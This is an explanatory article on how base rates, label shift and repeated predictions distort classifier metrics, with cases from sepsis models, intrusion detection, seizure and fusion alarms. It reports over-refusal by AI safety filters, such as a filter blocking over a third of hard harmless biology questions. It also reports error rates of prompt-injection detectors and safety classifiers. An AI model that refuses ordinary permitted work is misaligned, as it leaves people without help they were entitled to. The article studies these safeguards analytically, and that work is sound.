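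An error in the estimated prevalence makes the adjusted risk wrong too. If the hospital assumes a prevalence of 1% but the true figure is 0.5%, it will read a balanced-set score of 0.99 as a 50% risk when the actual risk is 33%. That is a much smaller mistake than ignoring prevalence and reading the score as a 99% risk.

The GitHub study shows that a threshold chosen on one population can work poorly on another. For each of three models, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the balanced benchmark. They then applied these thresholds to 46 outside scripts, where 31.5% of the cases were positive. All three models had a lower F1 score than with the default threshold of 0.5, because recall rose but precision fell by more. The lower prevalence is probably only part of the reason, since the outside scripts also differed from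 the benchmark in other ways.

Since 2023, several papers have applied the same idea when reporting results, including the satellite-radar paper that tests at 5% positives and Tuzhykov's paper, which gives estimates at prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) covers detectors for hostile instructions in the text that an AI system receives from its tools. It reports how many texts per million a detector would send for a second check if 1% of the texts carried an attack, a number that someone planning a workflow can use directly.

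### When the negatives in use are harder

All of this assumes that only the prevalence changes between testing and use, while the distribution of scores within each class, positive and negative, stays the same. Researchers call this kind of change in prevalence label shift.

The condition fails if the negatives in use look more like positives than the test negatives did. Suppose negatives in use get a score of 0.99 three times as often as test negatives did. The likelihood ratio for that score is then 33 instead of 99. At a prevalence of 1%, the real probability is 25%, but the correction would still give 50%.

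The GitHub study measured such a failure. With the benchmark's recall and false-positive rate, the formula predicts a precision of 77.9% on the 46 outside scripts. The observed precision was 71.7%. Recall was 81.8%, higher than on the benchmark, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.47% to 14.86%. A likely reason for the increase is that the benchmark contained only cases on which a rule-based tool and human reviewers had agreed, which would have removed many of the ambiguous ones.

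Harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones can raise the false-alarm rate much further. In the prompt-injection study, the false-alarm rate on harmless inputs that resembled attacks was 57%, and training on such inputs lowered it to 22%.

Test negatives can also be harder than real ones. Tuzhykov deliberately filled the test with difficult harmless messages. The filter flagged 5.8% of those that were near-copies of harmful messages, 1.3% of ordinary messages on the same topics, and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. On a platform where most messages are everyday chat, the false-positive rate could be lower than in the test. (Zero out of 99 is still compatible with a rate of 3% or so.)

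Positive cases can also differ between testing and use. Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's messages, and recall was 93.6% on those written by Claude but 67.9% on those written by Qwen models. The Qwen figure is rough because those models supplied only a small control group, with 28 harmful messages. But if harmful messages from real people are also harder to catch, the precision formula will have the wrong rate of true positives as well as false positives.

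### The base-rate argument in security

Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, the task of spotting attackers in a computer network. Axelsson argued that a useful detector needs a very low false-positive rate as well as high recall. His argument concerns detectors that look for unusual behaviour, not ones that match the known signatures of past attacks.

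*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells Axelsson's illustration. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if the test catches everyone who has the disease, it gives about 100 false positives for each true one, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people who hear the example think a positive result is bad news, a fallacy that comes from looking at the low false-positive rate and forgetting how rare the disease is.

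A network produces far more cases than a clinic. Suppose it logs a million actions a day and 20 of them belong to an attack. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand gives about 1,000 false alerts a day, so precision is below 2% even if the detector catches all 20. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 50,000. Erbacher recalls that none of the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time was practical, because none could get its false-positive rate below one in a thousand, and thinks people still don't have a clear idea of how low the rate must be.

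The living-off-the-land study had the same problem. Its detector looks for malicious commands. When the researchers checked it for false positives so they could adjust it, they found far more than they had expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They decided not to reduce the false positive rate much further because the detector would then miss more attacks. They preferred to have human analysts review the alerts, which is reasonable if the analysts have time to look at them all.

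A high share of false alerts doesn't prove that rarity is the cause. The GitHub study also ran a rule-based analyser on its 46 outside scripts. One of its checks looks for a security risk: scripts that might publish software from an unauthorised copy of a project. Nine of the 46 scripts had this fault, a prevalence of almost 20%. The check found eight of the nine, but it also flagged 29 of the 37 scripts without the fault, so only eight of its 37 warnings were correct. That precision of 22% is barely above the prevalence, which means that the warnings carried almost no information and the check would have done badly at any prevalence.

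The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as an alert. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a defence for AI systems that connect to outside tools. The defence can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer. If both referrals and denials count as alerts, its recall is 94.77% and its false-positive rate is 11.70%. If only denials count, recall in the same run is 0.80% and the false-positive rate is 1.51%, so the defence denied a larger share of harmless requests than of attacks.

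Reviewers would have received 68.5% of the test traffic, which would rule the system out for most uses, according to the paper. But that workload was partly a result of the test's mix of requests, because the published rates are consistent with each other only if about 70% of the test requests were attacks. If 1% of requests were attacks, the same rates would send about 11% of traffic to reviewers, and more than nine in ten of those referrals would be harmless.

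### Filters on AI chatbots

Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with making weapons. Nobody knows exactly how many of the messages are harmful, so the companies usually publish a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the filter flags. It combines true and false positives:

flag rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If harmful messages are very rare, nearly every flag is a false positive and the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate.

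*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built for its Claude models. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the filter on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, scoring queries without affecting the answers. The filter flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. At its false-positive rate, the GitHub model would produce about 95,000 false alerts per million negative cases.

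The flag rate alone doesn't determine the precision. If one query in 100,000 were harmful and the filter caught every one, 10 of every 500 flags would be true, a precision of 2%. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the precision would be 20%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% flag rate a refusal rate on harmless queries, which treats every flag as false. That is nearly right if harmful queries are as rare as in these examples, but it overstates the false positives if they are more common.

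The same page says that this is 87% lower than the earlier version's 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals when the earlier filter was added to Claude, and Anthropic noted at the time that the rise was not statistically significant. The new figure is a direct count of flagged queries. The new filter probably flags far fewer harmless queries, but the 87% is not an exact comparison.

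The low rate comes partly from using two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little computing, checks all the traffic, and passes about 5.5% of it, or 55,000 queries per million, to a more accurate one. The second flags at most 500 of those 55,000, so the first has a precision below 1%. This does little harm because a false positive at the first step only uses some extra computing. The same design would be impractical if the 55,000 queries went to human reviewers, as referrals do in the tool defence above.

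For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, Anthropic published the rate per session instead of per message. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, or fewer than 50,000 per million. Converting this to a rate per message requires knowing how long the sessions are. If they averaged ten messages and each affected session had one trigger, the rate would be fewer than 5,000 per million messages. These filters also cover much more than the earlier one, including cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and they send flagged requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them.

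Later announcements gave relative changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither percentage can be converted to a number per million without the starting rates for biology and cybersecurity.

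Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a false positive. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. When the earlier Fable 5 launched, its filter was intended to block almost all biology, so blocking a student's harmless question about cells could count as a correct positive under that definition, even if the student considered it a false one. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

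An average over all traffic also hides how much the rate of wrong flags varies between kinds of questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Both sets are harmless. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the researchers attribute the problem to the classifier's limited ability and think it can be reduced.

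Fable 5 had a similar problem at its launch settings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the model evaluation company Vals AI. The score on the hardest GPQA questions was 93.18% when the weaker model answered the questions the filter had blocked, but 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 37% of these questions, yet the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

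Anthropic chose this deliberately. It said in August that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that it had set the filter to block some requests that were very likely harmless because it would otherwise have had to delay the model by weeks or months. In the cost model of the previous section, accepting 499 false flags to stop one harmful request means treating a miss as 499 times as bad as a false flag. That is easy to defend if the miss could help somebody make a biological weapon. The false flags mainly affect people who work in the blocked fields. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

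## Repeated predictions: what gets counted once

When a model scores patients every 15 minutes with a four-hour window, its testers must decide whether the 16 predictions about one onset of sepsis count as 16 results or as one. Handler and colleagues use two imaginary classifiers, X and Y, which each make ten predictions about every event, to show how much this choice can matter.

Suppose there are ten events, each with ten predictions that should be positive, for a total of 100. Classifier X flags all ten predictions for five of the events and none for the other five. Classifier Y flags five of the ten predictions for every event. Both have 50 true positives and 50 false negatives, so their recall is 50%. If they also make the same number of false positives, their precision is equal, and if these counts match at every threshold, their precision-recall curves are identical. But Y gives at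 least one warning for all ten events, while X misses five of them.

Counting predictions can also make a classifier look better than it is. In another of Handler and colleagues' examples, an alarm system makes eight predictions around two cardiac arrests, and six of those predictions should be positive. The system flags two of the six, both for the same arrest, and raises one false alarm. Counting each prediction gives a recall of 33% and a precision of 67%. For a nurse on the ward, though, the system caught one of the two arrests, and only one of its three alarms gave her new information.

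### How frequent scoring makes positives rarer

If 100 patients each stay in hospital for one day and three develop sepsis, the prevalence is 3% per stay. A model that scores every patient every 15 minutes makes 9,600 predictions that day. With a four-hour prediction window, 16 predictions are labelled positive for each patient who develops sepsis, provided it begins at least four hours after admission. That makes 48 positives, or 0.5% of all predictions. If the patients stayed for ten days and three developed sepsis, the prevalence would be 0.05% per prediction but still 3% per stay.

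By the formula in the previous section, a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 4% give a precision of 32% at a prevalence of 3%, but only 7% at a prevalence of 0.5%. In practice, recall and the false-positive rate also change with the unit, so precision may fall by more or less than this. A longer window raises the prevalence and therefore, at least on paper, the precision. With a 12-hour window, each onset could fall within the windows of 48 predictions, and the prevalence would be up to 1.5%.

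Frequent scoring also turns small error rates into many errors. A ward with 30 beds, each scored 96 times a day, produces 2,880 predictions a day. A false-positive rate of 1%, which would look excellent in most test reports, gives about 29 false positives a day, or one every 50 minutes.

### Four ways to score the same stay

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to evaluate such a model. A fourth is common for alarm systems. Suppose a model scores every patient once an hour for the risk of developing sepsis within the next six hours. Anna develops sepsis 30 hours after admission. Ben stays for 50 hours and never develops it.

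**Fixed time before onset.** The testers keep one score per patient, taken six hours before sepsis begins, so Anna's comes from hour 24. Ben never develops sepsis, so they have to assign him an onset time. If they use the end of his stay, his score comes from hour 44, when he is nearly well enough to go home and the model can easily tell him apart from Anna. Onset matching avoids this by giving Ben the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient, provided his own stay is at least that long. If he is matched with Anna, his score also comes from hour 24. When Do and colleagues tried onset matching on US intensive care records, the AUROC fell by 0.14. Even with matching, the method requires knowing exactly when sepsis will begin, which nobody on a ward knows.

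**Highest score per patient.** The testers keep Anna's highest score from before her sepsis and Ben's highest score from his whole stay. The result shows whether each patient would ever have triggered an alert. But the testers need to know the onset time to decide where Anna's scores stop, and the result depends on how long each patient stayed. Ben has 50 scores and Anna has 30, so he has more chances of a high score by luck, which counts against the model. Onset matching raised the AUROC by 0.04 on the US records.

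The bias can also run the other way. The patient-level analysis by Tuttle and colleagues kept only the last eight hours before onset for patients like Anna. The median stay without sepsis was 4.7 hours, so many patients like Ben had very few scores that could trigger a false alert. A false alert about Anna at hour 10 would also go uncounted, because it came before her eight-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that recall and specificity each make sense on their own in this method, but that an AUROC combining them doesn't match any real decision, because they cover different stretches of time.

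Under continuous evaluation, as Do and colleagues call it, testers count **every prediction**. Anna's six scores from hours 24 to 29 are positive, and her 24 earlier scores and all 50 of Ben's are negative. The testers use her onset time to label the scores, as any test must, and to stop counting when sepsis begins, but not to pick out favourable scores. A patient who stays for a month supplies far more predictions than Anna, so Do and colleagues weighted the scores to allow for this. Ben's last calm hours are easy negatives here too. Onset matching removes them, which lowered the AUROC by 0.06 on the US records, but Do and colleagues prefer to keep them because a live system does score patients who are about to go home.

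Recall is calculated over events, and precision over alerts. Anna's sepsis counts as caught if at least one alert arrives in the six hours before it, and precision is the share of all alerts that are correct. Again, the testers need the onset time only for marking. A longer stay gives the model more time to send false alerts, so testers need to divide the number of false alerts by the hours of monitoring. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a paper on alarms that monitor a language model's output as the model writes it, points to this practice in intensive care, where researchers fix the share of events caught and then report precision and alarms per patient-hour.

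The number of alarms per patient-hour can be high. At a threshold that gave 80% recall, the model that Do and colleagues tested in Berlin produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis. On a 20-bed unit where nobody was developing sepsis, that would be 11 alarms an hour.

The formula for precision in the previous section doesn't apply to this fourth method, because it works only if recall and precision count the same thing. If one correct alert is counted for each event caught, precision is the number of events caught divided by the sum of that number and the number of false alerts. Testers differ on whether to ignore extra correct alerts about the same event, count them as true or count them as false.

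### One model, three results in Berlin

Do and colleagues compared the first three methods on a single model. They trained a neural network on US intensive care records and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Of these stays, 4,134 (10.3%) involved sepsis. Every hour, the network estimated the patient's probability of developing sepsis within the next six hours.

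The AUROC was 0.67 when every prediction counted, 0.61 at a fixed six hours before onset, and about 0.67 for the highest score per patient. Onset matching raised the highest-score result by 0.08, to about 0.75, but made little difference to the other two. The same predictions about the same patients can therefore yield AUROCs from 0.61 to about 0.75, depending on the test.

No single scoring method always gave the highest AUROC. On held-out US records, where the model did better overall, scoring at a fixed time before onset without matching gave a slightly higher AUROC than counting every prediction. In Berlin it gave the lowest. Readers therefore can't estimate the AUROC of continuous scoring by subtracting a few points from a published fixed-time AUROC. Do and colleagues found that the scoring method had similar effects with two other types of neural network, which suggests that the cause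 is the scoring and not the particular model.

### The Epic model, by patient and by prediction

Wong and colleagues tested the Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters at the four health systems, counting each emergency department visit or hospital stay as one encounter. About 3.3% involved sepsis. At each health system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis encounters before onset. They then used the same threshold to score every prediction, with windows of four hours, 12 hours and the whole hospital stay.

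| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision per prediction, 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Precision per prediction, 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision per prediction, whole stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction, 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
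| AUROC per prediction, whole stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Precision is 13% to 26% per encounter and 2% to 4% per prediction with a four-hour window. It falls mainly because sepsis is less prevalent among predictions than among encounters. At Michigan, 4.1% of the analyzed encounters involved sepsis. The recall of 25%, false-positive rate of 4% and precision of about 1.5% per prediction imply that only about 0.2% of predictions were followed by sepsis within four hours.

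When the window is the whole stay, precision returns to between 13% and 26%, because an alert counts as correct even if sepsis begins a week later. AUROC falls as the window gets longer, because the positives include many scores from long before onset, when there was less for the model to detect. So if one vendor reports results for a four-hour window and another for the whole stay, the first will tend to have lower precision and higher AUROC, even if they are selling the same model.

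Wong and colleagues say that, with a 12-hour window, a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis. If every flagged score sent an alert, the number would be higher, because 21 to 35 is the number of flagged scores for each correct one, and a single case can have up to 48 correct ones in 12 hours. With the whole stay as the window, the figure is 4 to 8, which they suggest could be useful for deciding whom to put on a sepsis watchlist. That seems sensible, because staff add a patient to a list once and can then monitor them for days.

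At the four health systems, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.07 between the encounter and the four-hour window, far less than the drop from 0.86 to 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found at three hospitals near Boston. (When Tuttle and colleagues also muted repeat alerts, their AUROC fell further, to 0.53, barely better than guessing.)

The length of the window doesn't explain the difference. Tuttle and colleagues used eight hours, and so did Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Dutta's team ran the Epic model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system, and the AUROC fell only from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per prediction.

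A more likely reason is the way Tuttle and colleagues calculated the average. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They computed a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. A patient in her third hour was therefore compared only with other patients in their third hour.

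Sepsis usually begins early in a hospital stay. At the Boston-area hospitals, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission. The model's scores were also high early on, with 13.6% of predictions reaching the threshold in the first two hours and between 1.7% and 2.9% after that. Pooling all the predictions improves the model's measured performance because its scores are higher at the time of the stay when sepsis is most common. Averaging by hour removes this effect.

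A program could use only the time since admission, giving every patient a high score for the first 12 hours and a low one afterwards. If 70% of the predictions labeled positive and 30% of those labeled negative come from those 12 hours, its pooled AUROC is 0.70. Its hour-by-hour AUROC is 0.5, because all patients have the same score at any given hour of their stay. The pooled AUROC is still relevant, since a ward contains patients at different stages of their stay and a nurse may have to choose between them. But this program only identifies who was admitted recently, which the nurse can find out without software.

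Two other differences probably contributed. The hourly checks began two hours after admission, which excluded cases that began earlier and may have been easier to predict. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The Boston-area hospitals also used Epic's general version of the model, while the other systems had trained or tuned it on their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues expect local tuning would have improved their results. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences matters, so the 0.62 is better read as the result of one strict test than as the Epic model's typical per-prediction performance.

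### Why 93 predictions are not 93 separate chances

If each prediction about a patient were an independent draw, the chance of at least one false positive in n predictions would be

1 − (1 − a)^n

where a is the false-positive rate per prediction. At Michigan, the median patient received 93 predictions, and the false-positive rate per prediction was 4%. The formula gives 1 − 0.96^93, or 98%. In fact, the model flagged about 17% of the encounters without sepsis.

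The comparison is rough. The number of predictions per patient varied widely, with the middle half of patients receiving between 19 and 299. The 4% includes early flags on patients who later developed sepsis, whereas the 17% excludes those patients. But these problems are too small to explain the gap. If the predictions were independent, even a patient with only 19 would have a 54% chance of a false positive. Three-quarters of patients had at least 19 predictions and half had at least 93, so the model would have flagged more than 60% of patients overall.

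The main reason is that a patient's scores tend to stay similar. Fifteen minutes later, the patient has the same age and diagnoses and usually the same blood results. A patient with a long-term illness that looks like sepsis may be flagged all day, while most patients never come near the threshold. At Michigan, about as many patients had false positives as if each patient had received only four or five independent predictions. MetroHealth shows the same pattern with a median of only 11 predictions. With a false-positive rate of 4%, the formula predicts that 36% of encounters without sepsis would be flagged, but the model flagged about 4%.

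True positives cluster in the same way. Recall per prediction at Michigan was 25% with a four-hour window. If the 16 predictions before an onset were independent, the model would flag at least one of them 99% of the time. At the same threshold, it flagged only 60% of the sepsis encounters, even counting flags from earlier in the stay. In this respect, the Epic model is less like Handler and colleagues' Y than their X, which flags some events repeatedly and misses others completely.

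Clustering doesn't change the total number of false positives. On the 30-bed ward with a false-positive rate of 1%, there are still about 29 a day. If they were independent, they would affect about 19 of the 30 patients. If they cluster, they might all come from three or four, which spares the other patients unnecessary tests. The number of alerts the nurses receive, 29 or only three or four, depends on how the system handles repeats.

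### Counting alarms in epilepsy, factories and fusion reactors

The same problem arises wherever software monitors a continuous signal. In *CG-MambaNet*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that tries to predict epileptic seizures up to 30 minutes ahead from brain-wave recordings. They tested it on each patient after training it only on the others. On recordings from 22 children and teenagers, the model made 112 false predictions an hour when each ten-second stretch counted separately, and 0.32 an hour when each alarm counted once.

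To turn predictions into alarms, Chen and colleagues averaged the score over the last minute. An alarm began when the average had stayed above a threshold for 30 seconds and ended when it had stayed below for 60. An alarm counted as correct if any part of it fell in the half hour before a seizure. Averaging filters out brief false predictions, so part of the 350-fold difference is a real change in the system. (The 112 is rough, since the published specificity of 76.5% implies about 85 an hour.) The alarm rate, about eight false alarms a day, is closer to what a patient would notice, but it counts an hour-long alarm the same as a one-minute alarm.

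Event recall can also be high by chance. A simpler version of the seizure model, without two of its components, produced 2.34 false alarms an hour. If short alarms went off at random at that rate, at least one would fall in 69% of all half-hour periods, so the system would seem to predict most seizures even though its alarms were unrelated to them. At 0.32 an hour, random alarms would fall in only 15% of those periods. Without the false-alarm rate, high event recall is therefore very weak evidence that a model can predict seizures.

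An alarm that stays on for hours may overlap several attacks, and a loose definition of recall would count all of them as detected. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), which deals with attacks on industrial control systems such as those that run factories, avoids this by pairing each alarm with at most one attack and each attack with at most one alarm, in chronological order. It reports the alarm burden separately. The paper calls this approach deliberately conservative. During a long attack campaign, one long alarm might be exactly what the operators want.

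*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) examines how well existing metrics handle such cases. Many metrics for detecting faults in sensor data count each moment separately, so they can give the same score to one prompt alarm and to a late alarm that flickers on and off, if both cover the same amount of the fault. One popular correction treats the whole fault as detected if the system flags any moment of it. A single lucky guess then earns full credit, and such a guess is more likely when the fault lasts longer.

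Wagner and colleagues listed nine properties that a metric should have. For example, a second alarm about the same fault should lower the score, and an earlier first alarm should raise it. None of the 37 metrics they analysed had all nine, so they designed two that do. Not everyone will want all nine. Wagner and colleagues assume that every alarm is a burden, which is true when an engineer has to investigate each one, but much less so when the alarms only go into a log.

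The fusion study, *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, uses one of the strictest versions of event scoring. A disruption counts as caught only if an alarm comes at least 40 milliseconds before it, the time allowed for the reactor's protective system to respond. Only one alarm per disruption can count as correct. Repeats, late alarms and alarms during normal runs count as false. The paper also reports the number of false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation.

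On data from DIII-D, a US fusion reactor, the best model ranked runs by how likely they were to end in a disruption, using only scores available by the deadline. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.82. But when the researchers fixed a threshold in advance and scored the alarms, the F1 score was only 0.38. The two metrics measure different things, so the difference isn't a loss in itself. It is more worrying that the alarms were unstable. When the researchers trained the same model three times, the F1 scores were 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61, while the area under the curve stayed between 0.77 and 0.87 and so gave little sign of the instability.

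Counting a late alarm as false makes sense when the protective system can do nothing with less than 40 milliseconds of warning. Hospitals rarely have such a sharp cut-off. An alert ten minutes before a patient collapses may be less useful than one two hours before, but it still has some value, and a second alert may matter if nobody acted on the first.

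## What each alert is worth

Counting one warning per event removes the repeats, but it still weights all caught events equally and all false alerts equally. Net benefit has the same limit, since it gives every false alert the same weight. Handler and colleagues propose giving each prediction its own value, which depends on when it comes, what staff have already heard, and what would have happened without it.

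### What has to be true for counts to work

Precision and recall describe a workflow correctly only if true predictions always help and false ones always harm. But a correct alert can do harm. Handler and colleagues mention a resuscitation team that has to leave a patient in cardiac arrest to answer each new alarm, so even a correct repeat alarm takes people away from the bedside. A false alert can also help, for instance by giving staff practice in a response they rarely need.

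For test results to predict performance in use, every prediction also has to matter equally. If a program checks every ten seconds whether a patient's kidneys will start to fail within the next hour, it has 360 chances to be right about a single case of kidney failure, but the doctor needs only one correct alert, or perhaps two.

Relying on counts also means assuming that a right prediction gains exactly as much as the opposite prediction would have lost. Handler and colleagues imagine two hospitals that use cameras and a classifier to predict when a clinician is about to enter a patient's room with unwashed hands. A positive prediction sets off an alarm, and the clinician washes. The government pays Hospital One $10 whenever a clinician washes. It pays Hospital Two the same, but also fines it $20 whenever a clinician doesn't.

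If 100 clinicians at each hospital are about to forget and the alarm catches 70 of them, recall is 70% at both. At Hospital One, the alarm also brings in 70% of the available money, $700 out of $1,000. Hospital Two earns $700 too, but it pays $600 in fines for the 30 misses, so it receives only 54% of the money that changes hands.

### Giving each prediction a value

Utility-based metrics first give each prediction a value between −1 and +1, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Handler and colleagues add up these values in a table that resembles a confusion matrix, with one row for alerts and one for no alert. The columns separate helpful predictions from harmful ones, rather than true from false, so a correct alert that only annoyed the nurse goes under harm.

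Two extra columns show what the opposite prediction would have done. When the classifier gave no alert, they record the benefit an alert would have brought if an event followed, or the harm a needless alert would have done if none did.

Handler and colleagues consider two metrics particularly useful for systems that send alerts, and these two need only three of the totals. B is the benefit from the alerts that the classifier sent, H is the harm from the alerts that it sent, and M is the benefit that it missed by staying silent:

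u-precision = B / (B + H)

u-recall = B / (B + M)

These are ordinary precision and recall if each true alert is worth 1, each false alert is worth −1 and each missed alert would have been worth 1. The 54% for Hospital Two comes from a related ratio that replaces M with the harm done by not alerting.

Their worked example has eight predictions and two events. Staff value the first correct alert about an event at 1. Each further correct alert about the same event is a nuisance worth −0.2, and a false alert is worth −1. Staff don't rely on the alerts, so the absence of an alert does no harm.

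| Prediction | What was coming | Ordinary count | Value | Value of the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silence | Event 1 | False negative | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2. Alert | Event 1 | True positive | +1 | 0 |
| 3. Alert | Event 1 | True positive | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4. Silence | Event 1 | False negative | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5. Alert | Nothing | False positive | −1 | 0 |
| 6. Silence | Nothing | True negative | 0 | −1 |
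| 7. Silence | Event 2 | False negative | 0 | +1 |
| 8. Silence | Event 2 | False negative | 0 | −0.2 |

Event 2 could have had only one useful alert, so the rules credit the whole missed benefit to prediction 7 and treat an alert at prediction 8 as a repeat. (The published summary puts the 0.2 for prediction 8 in the wrong row, which changes neither u-precision nor u-recall.)

Ordinary counting gives a precision of 2/3 (0.67) and a recall of 2/6 (0.33). With the values, B is 1, H is 1.2 and M is 1, so u-precision is 0.45 and u-recall is 0.50. The u-recall is easy to accept because the system warned staff about one of the two events.

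The new precision is harder to accept, because it depends on the −0.2, and that number is only an illustration. Other values for a repeated correct alert give these results:

| Value of a repeat | B − H | u-precision | u-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The last row follows another of their scenarios, in which a repeat alert is a mildly useful reminder. Recall falls in that row because each time the classifier gives no alert before an event, it now misses a small benefit.

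When not alerting does no harm, a u-precision below 0.50 means that the alerts do more harm than good. Here, the system is worth keeping if staff find a repeated alert slightly helpful, but not if they find it slightly annoying.

The value assigned to a false alert matters even more. A value of −1 means that one false alert cancels out one good alert, which suits only staff who wouldn't act on a risk below 50%. For staff who would act on a risk of 5%, a false alert is worth −1/19, and if a correct repeat is still worth −0.2, the u-precision rises to 0.80. But then a correct repeat counts as almost four times as bad as a false alert, which few nurses would accept, so nobody can sensibly choose these values one at a time.

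These rules also don't reward speed. An alert at prediction 1 would have warned staff sooner than the one at prediction 2, but its value in the table is −0.2, as though it repeated the later alert. Handler and colleagues allow values to change with time and describe their own rules as illustrative. A hospital where minutes matter would need rules that give earlier alerts a higher value.

### Where the values come from

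"If utility values are correctly assigned," Handler and colleagues write, the new metrics necessarily reflect true performance better than the old ones. That is correct, but the hard part is assigning the values. They have to come from the people who receive the alerts or bear the consequences, and those people may disagree. A nurse who has to answer a repeat alert would value it differently from a doctor who is glad of the reminder.

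The values also depend on how the information reaches people. Suppose a screen shows that a patient's blood pressure may soon collapse, and a clinician begins checking the patient more often. The next prediction, a false negative, replaces the warning on the screen. The clinician is reassured and goes back to checking less often, which harms the patient. If the warning had come as an alert, the false negative would have produced no message, and Handler and colleagues think it very unlikely that the absence of a message would have led anybody to relax. So the same predictions can have different values on a screen and on a pager. Handler and colleagues don't intend their metrics for systems that show a risk continuously and never send an alert.

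Results from different hospitals also become harder to compare. Two hospitals could receive identical alerts but publish u-precisions of 0.45 and 0.33, only because their staff value repeats differently. Handler and colleagues point to earlier work by Jung and colleagues, who used a range for each value to allow for differences between sites. A range shows how far the result could move, but a reader at a third hospital still can't apply her own values. To do that, she needs the counts behind the result, which fit on a single line. In the worked example, they are one event caught, one missed, one repeat and one false alert.

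Fatigue is a harder problem, because the harm from one false alert depends on how many came before it. The method can handle this in principle, since Handler and colleagues let a value depend on earlier predictions and on how clinicians responded. But the rules they work through give the hundredth false alert the same penalty as the first, and a hospital that wanted a more realistic rule would have to know how quickly clinicians' attention declines. They also suggest two measures that need less knowledge, the share of patients with no unwanted alerts and the share with nine or more, an arbitrary threshold. U-precision is the same whether 90 false alerts concern 90 patients once each or ten patients nine times each, but the second measure distinguishes these cases.

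### Whether net benefit already does this

Net benefit compares a classifier with having no alerts, which scores zero. The only loss it counts from a missed case is therefore the benefit an alert would have brought, which matches what happens when a kidney warning fails to fire.

Net benefit can also account for the difference between the two hand-washing hospitals. Compared with having no alarm, each catch is worth $10 to Hospital One and $30 to Hospital Two, where it turns a $20 loss into a $10 gain. If a false alarm costs either hospital $5 in disruption, it weighs half as much as a catch at Hospital One and a sixth as much at Hospital Two. The same formula works for both hospitals, with a threshold of 33% at Hospital One and 14% at Hospital Two.

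By this measure, the 54% poorly describes what the alarm does for Hospital Two. Without the alarm, the hospital would have paid $2,000 in fines, and with it the hospital comes out $100 ahead. The $600 in fines for the 30 misses would have been due anyway, so it is odd to count them against the classifier. Handler and colleagues similarly object to Jung and colleagues counting a correct alert as a false negative if staff couldn't act on it, because the prediction wasn't responsible for the bad outcome. The alarm wasn't responsible for the fines for the misses either, unless clinicians had come to rely on it and stopped remembering for themselves.

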